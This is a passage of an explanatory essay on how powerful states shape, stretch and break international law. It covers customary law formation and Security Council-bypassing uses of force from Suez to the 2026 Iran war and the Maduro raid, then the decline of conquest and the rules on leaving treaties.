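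An exception is better judged by what the powerful state gives up for it and whether that state keeps its side of the bargain. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear-weapon states promised not to hand their weapons to anyone else. In the early 1960s the United States had been planning to share a nuclear fleet with its NATO allies, including West Germany. The Soviet Union strongly opposed the plan, and the United States dropped it before the two agreed on the treaty. The treaty was only part of the reason, since several allies had shown little enthusiasm. The United States also kept its practice of storing nuclear weapons on allied territory under American control.

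The five nuclear powers have been less faithful to their promise on disarmament. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must both pursue and conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mainly because the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow agreed to cuts. None of the five has given up its weapons, and the non-nuclear states have found no way to make them do so.

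## How do dominant states change customary law by their own conduct?

A state needs other governments' agreement to write an exception into a treaty, but customary law can change without negotiations because it comes from what governments do and what they say the law is. A powerful state that wants a new right can act as if it already had one and see how others respond. If enough of them copy or accept the act, the original breach becomes the first example of a new rule.

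### How a claim becomes a rule

Suppose a country with a large navy starts inspecting foreign ships 50 miles from its coast, where the law has let them sail freely. If it offers no legal reason, it is breaking the law. If it says that coastal states have a right to inspect ships there, other governments have to decide how to respond. A few may support the claim by starting their own inspections, and shipping nations may weaken it by protesting, but most governments will probably say nothing.

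A court may eventually have to decide whether the right exists. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) say that judges should look for practice and *opinio juris* separately. Practice includes physical acts and official statements, and can include deliberate inaction. It must be widespread, representative and consistent, but need not have lasted for any particular time.

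Evidence of *opinio juris* includes diplomatic notes, government legal opinions and the decisions of national courts. A UN General Assembly resolution cannot create a customary rule by itself, but it may show what states believe the law is. Silence can also show acceptance, but only if states were able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

Most claims never reach a court, so foreign ministries usually weigh this evidence themselves.

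### Why power helps

A state with bases on several continents and frequent military operations produces far more state practice than a small one. The United States also maintains that what armies do in operations matters more to customary law than what their manuals say (Heller 2025, *The Great Powers and the Formation of International Law*). This view gives less weight to countries that publish rules for war but seldom fight.

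Large governments also publish more legal opinion. The American *Law of War Manual*, for example, permits attacks on objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, as well as on those that contribute to military action. Heller found that the manual cites only American sources for this position. Its one example of a natural resource that armies may attack is the cotton that Union forces destroyed in the American Civil War. Yet governments that have published nothing as detailed may end up arguing over the American text.

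A strong state can also discourage protest. A government that depends on its aid or protection may keep quiet about an act it considers illegal. Under the Commission's test for silence, such caution does not count as consent, provided that judges recognise when a government was not free to react. The United States argues that silence rarely counts, and normally only when the act seriously harms the silent state. This position helps it resist rules it dislikes, but makes it harder to present other countries' silence as approval of American claims.

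Russia and China trust custom less than treaties. Soviet lawyers objected to the idea that a customary rule could bind a state against its will, and China often disputes Western claims that a rule has become customary. These doubts give both states a reason to protest early when the United States claims a new right.

### Specially affected states

In 1969 the International Court of Justice decided how West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands should divide the seabed of the North Sea. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted boundaries at an equal distance from the neighbouring coasts. Because the German coast curves inwards, this method would have left Germany with a small area. The Court held that equidistance had not become a customary rule. It explained that such a rule had to be based on the practice of states including those "whose interests were specially affected".

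The requirement makes sense for many subjects. A rule about shipping, for example, could hardly form without the countries that own ships or have coasts. But the Court did not explain how to identify specially affected states or whether they could block a rule. *The Specially-Affecting States Doctrine* (2018) cites one commentator's view that no custom can emerge if several specially affected states object, but that view does not specify how many objections are enough.

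The United States interprets the doctrine in a way that favours military powers. It argues that states with "a distinctive history of participation" in a matter must support a rule before it becomes customary. It therefore criticised the International Committee of the Red Cross's study of the customary laws of war for treating the practice of states with little experience of war as equal to that of states with a lot. Heller objects that, taken literally, this position gives the most warlike states a veto.

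A country being bombed has as much at stake in the rules on bombing as the country doing the bombing. Heller (2018) concluded in *Specially-Affected States and the Formation of Custom* that a coherent version of the specially affected states doctrine would give Global South countries more influence. The International Law Commission also warns in its commentary that "specially affected" does not refer to a state's power.

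A few strong states can prevent a customary rule from forming through their practice, even without a formal veto. In 1996 the International Court of Justice declined to find a specific customary ban on using nuclear weapons, partly because a number of states still relied on nuclear deterrence.

### Persistent objectors

A state that cannot stop a new customary rule may still be exempt from it if it objects persistently while the rule forms. The International Law Commission also requires the objections to be clear and known to other states, and the exemption lasts only as long as the state maintains its objections.

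A dominant power can resist an emerging customary rule, but it may not gain much by doing so. For decades the United States insisted that a country's territorial sea extended only three miles from shore, while more and more countries claimed twelve. In 1988 it adopted twelve miles. By then the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea had secured passage for ships through international straits, which had been one of Washington's main concerns.

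China similarly argued that custom gave foreign states absolute immunity from lawsuits in its courts, although many other countries allowed suits over commercial dealings. In 2023 it passed a law that allows some of these suits. Both countries probably came to see more benefit in the newer rule, so these changes do not show that custom compelled them.

A state cannot exempt itself from a peremptory norm by persistently objecting to it, so states that worry about such norms try to limit how many are recognized. Heller notes that the United States considers the existence of persistent objectors highly relevant to whether a norm is peremptory. Russia has suggested that enough objections can prevent such a norm from forming.

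### The Truman Proclamation

The most successful modern claim arose from interest in oil. Before 1945 the law of the sea gave each coastal state sovereignty over a narrow strip of water and treated the sea beyond it as the high seas. On 28 September 1945 Truman (1945) claimed for the United States the natural resources of its continental shelf, the shallow seabed that slopes away from the coast. The White House put the area at 750,000 square miles and said wartime advances in technology had made it possible to determine what resources lay under the sea more than three miles from shore.

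Truman gave reasons that any coastal country could use. He argued that the continental shelf was an extension of the land, that oil deposits might extend beneath it from the shore, and that a country needed to watch what others did near its coast. He kept the water above the shelf as high seas, open to all ships. Where the United States shared a shelf with a neighbour, he proposed that the two countries agree on a boundary "in accordance with equitable principles".

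Mexico made a similar claim a month later, and Argentina, Chile and others followed. In 1950 a committee of the International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, concluded that custom already gave coastal states control over their continental shelves. The American Branch of the International Law Association (1950) reported that the committee knew of no government protest against the claims it cited. Scharf (2013) recalls in *The Truman Proclamation on the Continental Shelf* that the British lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht called the result virtually "instant custom".

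In 1951 Lord Asquith, a British judge arbitrating an oil dispute in Abu Dhabi, found that the doctrine was not yet an established rule. But the International Law Commission adopted Truman's main idea in its draft articles that year, and governments included it in a 1958 treaty. The International Court of Justice (1969) described the proclamation as the starting point of the law on the subject. The Court also relied on Truman's two principles for boundaries, agreement and equity, when it rejected equidistance in the North Sea.

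American power drew attention to the claim, but the claim's terms probably did more to make it succeed. Every country with a continental shelf could gain by copying it, and foreign ships remained free to sail and fish above the shelf, so other governments had little reason to protest.

Other states also claimed more than Truman had. Chile and Peru claimed 200 miles of sea in 1947, and Costa Rica did so in 1948. In 1952 Chile, Ecuador and Peru jointly claimed sovereignty over the waters out to at least that distance. An article in a fisheries bulletin on the website of NOAA, the American ocean agency, describes small coastal states as the main threat to the freedom of the seas. The 1982 convention gave coastal states rights over fish and minerals out to 200 miles, though not full sovereignty. The United States did not join the convention but proclaimed its own 200-mile zone in 1983.

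### Humanitarian intervention after Kosovo

States were much less receptive to a claimed right of humanitarian intervention, which would let them use force without the Security Council's approval to stop atrocities in another country. Britain relied on this claim when NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999, and Belgium defended it before the International Court of Justice. Most other NATO members avoided claiming a general legal right. The German foreign minister, Klaus Kinkel, had said in 1998 that NATO's decision to threaten force should not become a precedent.

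In 2000 the Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, rejected "the so-called 'right' of humanitarian intervention" and said it had no legal basis. At the UN's 2005 World Summit, governments accepted a responsibility to protect people from genocide and other mass atrocities, but provided for collective force only through the Security Council.

This was a weak case for a new rule by the Commission's criteria. Few states had used force on this basis, fewer had claimed a legal right to do so, and a large and varied group had objected. Britain still claims the right, and invoked it again when it bombed Syrian chemical weapons sites in 2018. The United States has never formally claimed it. It offered no formal legal justification when it fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base in 2017 after a chemical attack on civilians. An attack made without a legal claim adds to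 state practice but gives no evidence of *opinio juris*.

The claim's failure did not stop the bombing of Yugoslavia or Syria, but it left the general prohibition of force in place, so other states could still call such attacks illegal.

### States unwilling or unable to act

The outcome is less clear for attacks on armed groups abroad. Before 11 September 2001, most states thought a country could use force in self-defence against such a group on another state's territory only if that state was responsible for the group's attack. The United States now argues that force is also lawful if the other state is unwilling or unable to stop the group. In a 2014 letter to the UN, it used this doctrine to justify striking Islamic State in Syria without the Syrian government's consent.

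In 2016, the international law scholars Elena Chachko and Ashley Deeks found that about ten countries had expressly supported the doctrine, including Britain, Germany, Canada, Australia, Turkey and Israel. Only a handful had clearly objected, but most countries had taken no clear position.

Statements by groups of states support the opposite conclusion. The Non-Aligned Movement, which has about 120 members, says that states should not rewrite or reinterpret Article 51 of the UN Charter. Heller estimates that the vast majority of states still hold the older view, and cites a common position the African Union adopted in 2024. Such statements are often general, so it is unclear how many members would oppose a particular strike.

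China says that using force against an armed group abroad requires the consent of the state where the group is based. Russia has taken both sides. In 2002 it claimed a right to attack Chechen fighters in Georgia because the Georgian government could not control the border, but in 2014 it insisted that American action in Syria needed either Syrian consent or the Security Council's approval.

The doctrine has enough support that states using it can defend their actions, but it lacks the widespread and representative acceptance that the Commission requires. People who treat silence as acceptance will think it is close to becoming law, but under the American government's own test, the silence of countries that the strikes did not harm should count for little.

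### Seabed mining

In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the seabed, including areas beyond any country's jurisdiction. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea designates the minerals there as the common heritage of mankind and puts the International Seabed Authority in charge of them. The United States has never joined the convention and treats mining in these areas as a freedom of the high seas. Within days of the order, The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for an American permit through its US subsidiary. In January 2026 the United States simplified its rules to let companies apply for exploration and mining rights together.

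China, France and many other members of the Authority objected. In July 2025 the Authority's council asked its experts to investigate whether companies with exploration contracts were breaching their obligations. The convention also forbids its roughly 170 members to recognise mining rights acquired outside its rules. If the members enforce this ban, it could be harder for an American licence holder to process or sell the minerals abroad.

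The American legal position dates back to at least 1980, when Congress passed a seabed mining law. Britain, France, West Germany, Japan, Italy and the Soviet Union soon adopted similar laws. But all six, or their successors, later joined the convention, which left the United States without its most important supporters.

The United States can argue that it persistently objected to the Authority's control, but its opponents can reply that it voted in 1970 for a General Assembly declaration that these minerals were the common heritage of mankind. The convention's wide membership is not decisive either. Baumert (2024) explains in *The Continental Shelf Beyond 200 Nautical Miles* that states may follow a treaty simply because they joined it, so their conduct towards non-members is better evidence of custom.

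The United States accepts much of the rest of the convention as custom. In December 2023 it used the convention's formulas to mark out about a million square kilometres of continental shelf beyond 200 miles from its coast. This fits Vagts's prediction that a hegemon would stay outside a treaty while claiming the parts it liked. Other states can object that governments negotiated the shelf and seabed rules as parts of one agreement.

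### Can a rival use the same right?

The legal scholar Michael Byers argued in *Custom, Power and the Power of Rules* (1999) that custom limits strong states as well as helping them. A state that claims a right under general customary law has to accept that every other state has it too. A government therefore has reason to consider how its rivals could use a right before claiming it.

Rivals borrow the legal claims that dominant states make. In 2015 Turkey argued that Syria was neither willing nor able to stop attacks from its territory, and it later invoked self-defence there against Kurdish forces that the United States had armed. Russia, which had condemned NATO's intervention in Kosovo, used the language of humanitarian intervention to defend its own invasions of Georgia and Ukraine and its annexation of Crimea. Russia's claims about abuses were unfounded. Most governments rejected its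 justification for invading Ukraine, so using a rival's argument did not make the invasion lawful.

The Kosovo campaign provides some direct evidence that governments anticipate this problem. Michael Matheson, the State Department's acting legal adviser at the time, later explained that NATO had avoided new doctrines that others might misuse. This supports Byers, but the concern changed what NATO said about the bombing without preventing it.

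The limit also depends on which other states could use the right. Chad and the United States would have the same legal right to strike armed groups overseas, but Chadian missiles threaten few governments. A dominant power has more reason for caution when a strong rival could use the same right. China holds more exploration contracts from the Seabed Authority than any other country, so its companies would be well placed to benefit if mining without the Authority's permission became lawful for everyone. The United States still went ahead with its 2025 order, even though the order was partly meant to reduce American dependence on China for minerals.

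## What happened when great powers used force without Security Council approval?

A permanent member of the Security Council can veto any penalty for its own use of force, so we have to look elsewhere for signs that the prohibition of force constrains it. For example, a government may change its plans on legal advice, or other countries may refuse to help with an attack they consider illegal.

### Suez, 1956

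Britain and France attacked Egypt in 1956 and then backed down. Egypt had nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. The two governments secretly arranged for Israel to invade so that they could step in on the pretext of separating the armies. Israel attacked on 29 October, and British and French aircraft began bombing Egypt two days later.

Gerald Fitzmaurice, the Foreign Office's legal adviser, warned that seizing the Suez Canal by force would be illegal. Anthony Nutting, a minister who resigned over the crisis, later recalled Prime Minister Anthony Eden saying of the lawyers, "For God's sake, keep them out of it." Eden still wanted a pretext that looked lawful, but legal advice did not change his plan.

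Britain and France vetoed action in the Council. The other members then used a procedural vote, which nobody can veto, to send the matter to the General Assembly. On 2 November the Assembly called for a ceasefire by 64 votes to 5. Britain stopped fighting four days later, and its last troops left before Christmas.

Financial pressure explains the retreat better than the vote does. Investors were selling sterling, and Britain's gold and dollar reserves fell by $279 million in November. Britain needed a loan from the International Monetary Fund, but the United States would not support one until Britain agreed to withdraw. After Britain agreed, the Fund made $1.3 billion available. France had arranged its own credit before the attack and was more willing to keep fighting, but could not do so without Britain.

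Law may have influenced Washington's decision to apply this pressure. President Eisenhower told Americans that there could be no law if they had one code for their opponents "and another for our friends". He was also angry that his allies had deceived him, and he feared that Arab governments would turn to Moscow. In the same week, Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary. The Assembly voted 50 to 8 to call on them to leave, but they stayed. The Assembly had opposed both interventions, but the United States had no hold over the Soviet Union similar to its power to hurt Britain's currency. Because of that vulnerability, Britain was not a dominant power on this matter, even though it was a permanent member of the Security Council.

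### Kosovo and Iraq

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 without the Council's approval. Two days into the campaign, Russia proposed a resolution demanding an end to the bombing. Only China and Namibia voted with Russia, and twelve members voted against. In June the Council put Kosovo under UN administration, and only China abstained. That decision gave the outcome a legal framework but did not approve the bombing, and NATO's members suffered few penalties for acting without a mandate.

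The British foreign secretary, Robin Cook, told his American counterpart, Madeleine Albright, that his lawyers had problems with using force without UN approval. According to her spokesman, James Rubin, she suggested that he get new lawyers. Like NATO's reluctance to proclaim a new doctrine, the exchange shows that senior officials knew of the legal doubts but went ahead anyway.

The United States and Britain justified invading Iraq in 2003 by arguing that Iraq had broken the terms of a Security Council ceasefire, which revived an earlier authorisation to use force. The Council had given that authorisation in 1990 to free Kuwait, then set ceasefire terms in 1991 that required Iraq to disarm. Opponents of the invasion replied that only the Council could decide to revive the authorisation. Many people remember the American justification as preventive self-defence, meaning force against a threat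 that is still distant. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* explains that the United States relied on the ceasefire breach instead. The essay is by a lawyer who had helped draft American letters to the Council on the use of force.

The United States, Britain and Spain sought another resolution on Iraq but gave up in March 2003 because they lacked the votes and France had promised a veto. Britain's attorney general, Peter Goldsmith, had advised on 7 March that there was a reasonable legal case for war without a new resolution, but that getting one would be safest. The head of the armed forces wanted a clearer answer, and on 17 March Goldsmith stated that the invasion would be lawful. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a deputy legal adviser at the Foreign Office, resigned. The British government worked harder to get a mandate and a firm legal opinion because of the law,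 but it went to war without the mandate.

The invasion did become harder to organise. Turkey's constitution permits foreign deployments only when they are legitimate under international law. On 1 March its parliament fell three votes short of letting American troops enter Iraq from the north, and the United States had to abandon that part of its plan. Most Turks also opposed the war for other reasons, so the law was only part of the reason for the result. The United States also paid for most of the war, whereas other countries had contributed about $54 billion of the roughly $61 billion spent on the 1991 war, which was authorised.

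The Security Council never approved the invasion of Iraq, but in May 2003 it recognised the United States and Britain as occupying powers. It also required them to put the country's oil revenue into a fund under international audit, which limited how they could use the money.

### Russia in Georgia and Ukraine

Russia sent its army into Georgia in August 2008 and said it was defending its peacekeepers and citizens in the breakaway region of South Ossetia. Investigators for the European Union found that Georgia had started the open fighting by shelling the region's capital. They thought Russia could lawfully defend its peacekeepers but had gone far beyond that. NATO and the EU suspended some of their dealings with Russia and resumed them within about a year.

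Russia made more effort to conceal and justify its use of force in Crimea in 2014. Its soldiers wore no insignia, and President Vladimir Putin at first denied that they were Russian. The disguise also helped militarily, because Ukrainian commanders could not be sure whom they were facing. Russia produced a letter from Ukraine's ousted president inviting it to intervene, then held a referendum and annexed the territory. It vetoed a Security Council resolution, and the General Assembly declared the referendum invalid by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions.

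When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it claimed to be defending two separatist republics in the country's east, which it had recognised as states three days earlier. It also accused Ukraine of genocide, an accusation D'Alessandra (2026) calls baseless in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*. After another Russian veto, the Council called an emergency session of the Assembly, where 141 states deplored the aggression and 5 voted against. Western governments imposed the sanctions described earlier.

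Russia broke the same rule in 2014 and 2022, and arguably in 2008, but the penalties became much heavier, so illegality cannot explain most of the difference. In 2022 Russia tried to take the capital of a large European country, which frightened its neighbours more than the war in Georgia had. Political alignments also affected votes in the General Assembly. On the invasion's third anniversary, the United States joined Russia in opposing a resolution that supported Ukraine, and only 93 states voted for it.

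### The June 2025 strikes on Iran

On 22 June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, nine days after Israel began attacking Iran. Washington said it was acting in collective self-defence of Israel. Galbraith (2025), in *United States Bombs Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, points out that this argument works only if Israel was itself acting in lawful self-defence. Israel said it had a last chance to stop Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons, and that the two countries were already in an armed conflict. American intelligence reports earlier that year had concluded that Iran had not decided to build a nuclear warhead and was at least a year from fitting one to a missile.

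The American position had changed since 1981, when Israel bombed the Osirak nuclear reactor in Iraq. The Council unanimously condemned that attack, and the United States argued that another state's capacity to do harm was not enough to justify force.

When the Council met after the 2025 strikes, only Israel clearly supported them. Algeria, China, Iran, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone questioned or rejected their legality. Iran gave warning before firing missiles at an American base in Qatar. Defenders intercepted them all, and a ceasefire followed.

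Customary law requires self-defence to be necessary and proportionate, and the United States stressed that it had attacked only the nuclear programme. Either legal advice or a wish to avoid a long war could explain this restraint.

### The seizure of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed military sites around Caracas, captured President Nicolás Maduro and his wife, and flew them to New York. Heinz reports in *Tracking Global Responses to US Aggression in Venezuela* that the raid killed about 75 people according to American officials and 100 according to Venezuelan officials. The United States called the raid a law enforcement operation with military support, which is not one of the UN Charter's exceptions to its ban on force. IFHV, a German institute for peace and humanitarian law, notes that in 2003 the United States and Britain at least tried to persuade other states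 that invading Iraq was legal. In its view, the statements about Venezuela seem designed to leave out international law. The Justice Department had advised only that, under American law, international law did not restrict the president.

Earlier US administrations had been more careful in how they justified force. Just Security's *International Law and the U.S. Military and Law Enforcement Operations in Venezuela* describes the American invasion of Panama in 1989 to capture its ruler, Manuel Noriega. President George H. W. Bush said that Panama's elected government had welcomed the operation and that Noriega's forces had killed an American serviceman. The General Assembly still called the invasion a flagrant violation of international law. Washington did not formally claim a right to restore democracy by force in either Panama or Grenada, which it invaded in 1983. Chatham House's *The US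 capture of President Nicolás Maduro* (2026) attributes this to fear that other countries would use the same argument to justify interventions the United States opposed.

A few lawyers defend the 2026 raid. Kontorovich (2026), in *Was Trump’s Maduro Operation Illegal?*, argues that force does not violate a country's sovereignty if its government consents. The United States regarded the opposition candidate Edmundo González as the winner of the 2024 election, and González reacted to the raid by saying Venezuelans were ready to rebuild their nation. Kontorovich accepts that states can abuse this reasoning, as Russia did in Crimea, but thinks each state must decide for itself whom to recognise.

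Most international lawyers reply that only the government in effective control of a country can consent, whether or not it won an election. González's statement also came after the raid, so it does not show that he invited the raid. The United States then weakened the argument further by working with Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, who became interim president, instead of installing González.

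Governments divided largely according to their relations with Washington. The EUISS, the EU's security research institute, surveyed the reactions. Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Uruguay and Spain jointly rejected the operation, China condemned it in very strong terms, and the Non-Aligned Movement objected at the UN. The leaders of Argentina, El Salvador, Ecuador and Israel welcomed Maduro's fall. In Africa, eight governments condemned the raid or called it an invasion, but most governments there either called for respect for international law or kept quiet. Any count of states for and against therefore depends heavily on how one classifies silence and statements that praised international law without mentioning the United States.

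Dill (2026) argues in *The illegality of the US attack against Venezuela is beyond debate* that other states' responses matter more for international law than the breach itself. If they treat an open violation as normal, later violators have less to fear. The immediate penalties were small. EUISS notes that Colombia's president, a critic of the raid, called Trump to calm relations and was invited to the White House.

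Eleven months later, the United States still had considerable influence over Venezuela. The Rio Times' *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date* (2026) reported on 3 December that Rodríguez remained in office and had reached an oil agreement with Washington. American officials wanted Venezuela to renew its top court and electoral authority before Rodríguez declared the presidency vacant, which would start a six-month period for calling an election. This plan is hard to reconcile with the claim that González was already president. The opposition leader, María Corina Machado, returned in October and wants a vote in 2027.

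### The 2026 war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the opening strikes. This time the United States offered a justification under the Charter. In a letter to the Security Council dated 10 March, it described its campaign as "necessary and proportionate actions in exercise of the inherent right of self-defense" (McBrien, 2026, *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on 'Operation Epic Fury' to UNSC*). The United States also claimed to be defending Israel. The letter came ten days after the attack began, although Article 51 requires an immediate report.

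Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's legal adviser, later set out the argument in more detail. He argued that the United States and Iran had been in an armed conflict for years, or at least since June 2025, so the February attack continued an existing war. In his view, a state need not keep reassessing whether force is necessary and proportionate once a conflict is under way. He added that the attack would have met those tests anyway because of Iran's threat to both countries.

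The essay in Just Security rejects this argument for confusing the law on how armies behave once they are fighting with the law on whether a state may start or restart the fighting. The American defence secretary had said that the June 2025 strikes led to a ceasefire and ended the war. If an old conflict were enough, Russia could have cited its fighting with Ukraine since 2014 to justify its 2022 invasion.

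Self-defence against a new threat was no easier to establish. Many lawyers accept that a state can use force before it is attacked if the attack is imminent. In its letter, the United States stretched the meaning of imminence to take account of Iran's conduct since 1979, including the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran and attacks by armed groups Iran supported. Yet the head of the US National Counterterrorism Center wrote in his resignation letter that Iran posed no imminent threat. Omani mediators had expected the nuclear talks to continue the following week.

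D'Alessandra also shows how often the administration changed its explanation. Officials variously cited protecting Iranian protesters, changing the regime and removing several kinds of threat. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Israel was going to attack anyway and that the United States struck first because Iran would retaliate against American forces. He later withdrew this explanation. D'Alessandra argues that a state involved in planning an attack cannot claim self-defence against the expected response.

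More than 100 international lawyers called the war on Iran a clear violation of the UN Charter. America's allies were more guarded. Britain, France and Germany said on the first day only that they had not taken part, while Canada and Australia supported action to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, according to Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026). All five had voted that week for a General Assembly resolution backing Ukraine. PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres condemned the American and Israeli strikes as well as Iran's attacks on its neighbours. In March the Security Council condemned Iran's attacks on the Gulf states and Jordan but did not mention the bombing of Iran. Verfassungsblog's *Condemning the Counterstrike Without the Cause*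 (2026) criticises this omission.

Israeli law professors Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen suggested that the mild Western response reflected general dissatisfaction with the existing law on the use of force. In reply, the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* calls the war aggression. Fear explains much of the allies' caution better than a change of legal opinion does. Trump had threatened critics with tariffs, and European countries needed American help against Russia. Canada and Australia endorsed the aim of the strikes without claiming they were lawful, so their statements are weak evidence of *opinio juris*.

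The war has hurt the United States. By the end of March, 13 American service members and nearly 2,000 people across the region had died, and oil prices had risen sharply. But most of the damage came from Iran's military response and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, and Iran would have had reason to respond the same way to a lawful attack. The law had a clearer effect on Spain and, at first, Britain, which restricted military cooperation to avoid complicity in a war they considered illegal.

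Military risk apparently influenced Washington's timing more than law did. Trump reportedly came close to attacking in January but waited because Israel and American commanders thought their defences against retaliation were not ready. A chance to kill Khamenei reportedly determined the date of the eventual attack.

The fighting did not produce a lasting settlement. In June the United States and Iran signed a preliminary agreement to extend a ceasefire by 60 days and reopen the strait, but they soon exchanged strikes again. The Straits Times' *Iran, US agree to halt attacks and renew talks* (2026) reported that an American official said on 28 June that the two sides had agreed to stop. Talks continued through Qatar in November, according to Arab News' *Qatari delegation visits Tehran for talks, Iranian official says*. Vestnik Kavkaza's *США больше не нуждаются в мирном соглашении с Ираном*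 reported that Trump later said he no longer needed an agreement and that the American blockade of Iranian ports would continue. Because a blockade is a use of force, the legal dispute also continues.

### Is Article 2(4) dead?

In his 1970 article *Who Killed Article 2(4)?*, Thomas Franck, who later developed the theory of legitimacy described above, counted about a hundred outbreaks of fighting in the Charter's first 25 years and blamed three developments. States increasingly fought through rebels and other proxies, which the Charter's drafters had not planned for. Nuclear missiles made it seem reckless to wait for an armed attack. The superpowers also used regional organisations to justify interventions in their own neighbourhoods, as the United States did in the Dominican Republic and the Soviet Union did in Czechoslovakia.

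Louis Henkin replied the following year that Franck had looked only at the rule's failures. He argued that wars between states had become less common, and that nobody could list the attacks that governments had considered and rejected. He also observed that no government was willing to declare the rule dead. After the invasion of Iraq, Franck wrote that Article 2(4) had died again.

More recently, the American law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell wrote that "the law against war appears to be dead", according to the University of Notre Dame. She lists violations by many countries and considers Russia's invasion of Ukraine the most serious since 1945. She thinks respect for the rule has collapsed, but she believes the rule remains valid no matter how states behave.

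In 1986 the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to an exception, whether or not the exception applies. By this standard, Russia's claim of self-defence in 2022 and the American letter to the Security Council about Iran in March 2026 both support Article 2(4), however poor the arguments. The raid on Caracas is more worrying because the United States barely tried to justify it under the Charter, although the same administration still sent the Iran letter nine weeks later.

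But a rule that every attacker invokes could remain valid while having little effect on who attacks whom, which was Franck's concern.

### The decline of conquest

Individual wars cannot show how many others the rule prevented, so some scholars have counted seizures of territory over two centuries. In *The Internationalists* (2017), Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro compared seizures before and after the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war as an instrument of policy.

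| | 1816–1928 | After 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Conquests | About one every 10 months | About one every 4 years |
| Average area seized per year | About 295,000 sq km | About 15,000 sq km |
| Average state's annual risk of losing territory | 1.33% | 0.17% |

In the earlier period, states seized an area equivalent to about eleven Crimeas each year. Hathaway and Shapiro exclude 1928 to 1948 from this comparison because they see those years as a transition. Germany, Japan and Italy conquered much land in that time, but other countries refused to recognise many of these conquests, and the victors of the Second World War reversed most of them.

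In a 2020 article on conquest since 1945, the American political scientist Dan Altman found that attempts to take over whole countries had become rare, but attempts to seize parts of them remained much more common than earlier researchers had thought. Attackers increasingly took small areas, often without inhabitants or a garrison, and hoped that the other side would not start a war to get them back.

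The two findings are compatible. A few large conquests account for much of the land seized before 1928, so the total area can fall sharply while small seizures continue. Altman's results make it harder to attribute that fall to a general respect for borders, because a government that takes an empty island and leaves the inhabited mainland alone may only be avoiding a war.

### Nuclear weapons, trade or law?

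Nuclear weapons probably explain much of the peace between the strongest states. The United States and the Soviet Union had reason to avoid a direct war whatever the Charter said. But most countries have no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally, and few of them have disappeared through conquest since 1945. Nuclear weapons also don't prevent every attack on territory, as when Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982.

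Trade gives states another reason not to conquer, because buying goods is usually easier than ruling a hostile population. Yet European states traded heavily with each other before 1914 and still went to war. The political scientist Peter Liberman found that conquerors such as Nazi Germany extracted a great deal of wealth from modern economies. Oil is even easier to take, which may be one reason Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990. Trade also does little to explain why borders have mostly held between poor neighbours that buy little from each other.

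A legal rule against conquest explains some facts that the other two accounts leave out. Countries have refused to recognise annexations even when they had no intention of fighting over them, and newly independent African states agreed in 1964 to keep their inherited colonial borders. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal argues that, because of the norm against conquest, strong states that win wars now more often replace a hostile government than absorb its country. The norm would then constrain the form of an intervention, which fits American conduct in Panama and Iraq.

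These causes are difficult to separate statistically because nuclear weapons, the Charter, American military alliances and the end of the European empires all came within a few decades. The United States also helped enforce the rule against conquest, most clearly in Kuwait, so some of the law's apparent effect depended on American power. Nuclear deterrence best explains the absence of war between the superpowers, while the legal norm better explains why so many weak countries kept their borders. That norm offers less protection against a dominant power that does not want territory. For example, the United States gained influence over Venezuela's government and an oil agreement without annexing any of the country's territory.

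## Does the freedom to leave a treaty empty it of force?

Many treaties let their members withdraw, though no state can withdraw from the customary ban on force. A dominant power that finds a treaty with a withdrawal clause inconvenient can lawfully end its obligations without bargaining for an exemption. A sceptic might conclude that such a treaty binds the strongest states only until they object.

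### The law on leaving

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, contains the general rules (FCDO, 1980). The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law.

Under Article 54, a state may leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties agree. If the treaty doesn't mention leaving, under Article 56 a state may not leave unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. A state leaving on either of those grounds must give at least twelve months' notice.

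The American law professor Laurence Helfer, in *Terminating Treaties*, cites a study of 142 randomly chosen agreements, 60 per cent of which had an exit clause. Most clauses require six or twelve months' notice but no reasons. Some treaties, notably those on arms control, require an explanation but generally let the departing state judge whether its reasons are good enough. The ABM Treaty on missile defence, for example, let either side leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests.

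A state that gives notice of withdrawal must keep complying with the treaty until the notice period ends, and it can revoke the notice before then. After it leaves, it remains responsible for earlier breaches and bound by any customary rules that the treaty repeats.

A state can also end or suspend a treaty because another party has broken it. Under Article 60, the breach must be material, meaning that it repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose. If the treaty is between two states, the injured side may then suspend or end it. In a larger treaty, the other members must agree unanimously to end it, though a member especially affected by the breach may suspend its obligations towards the violator.

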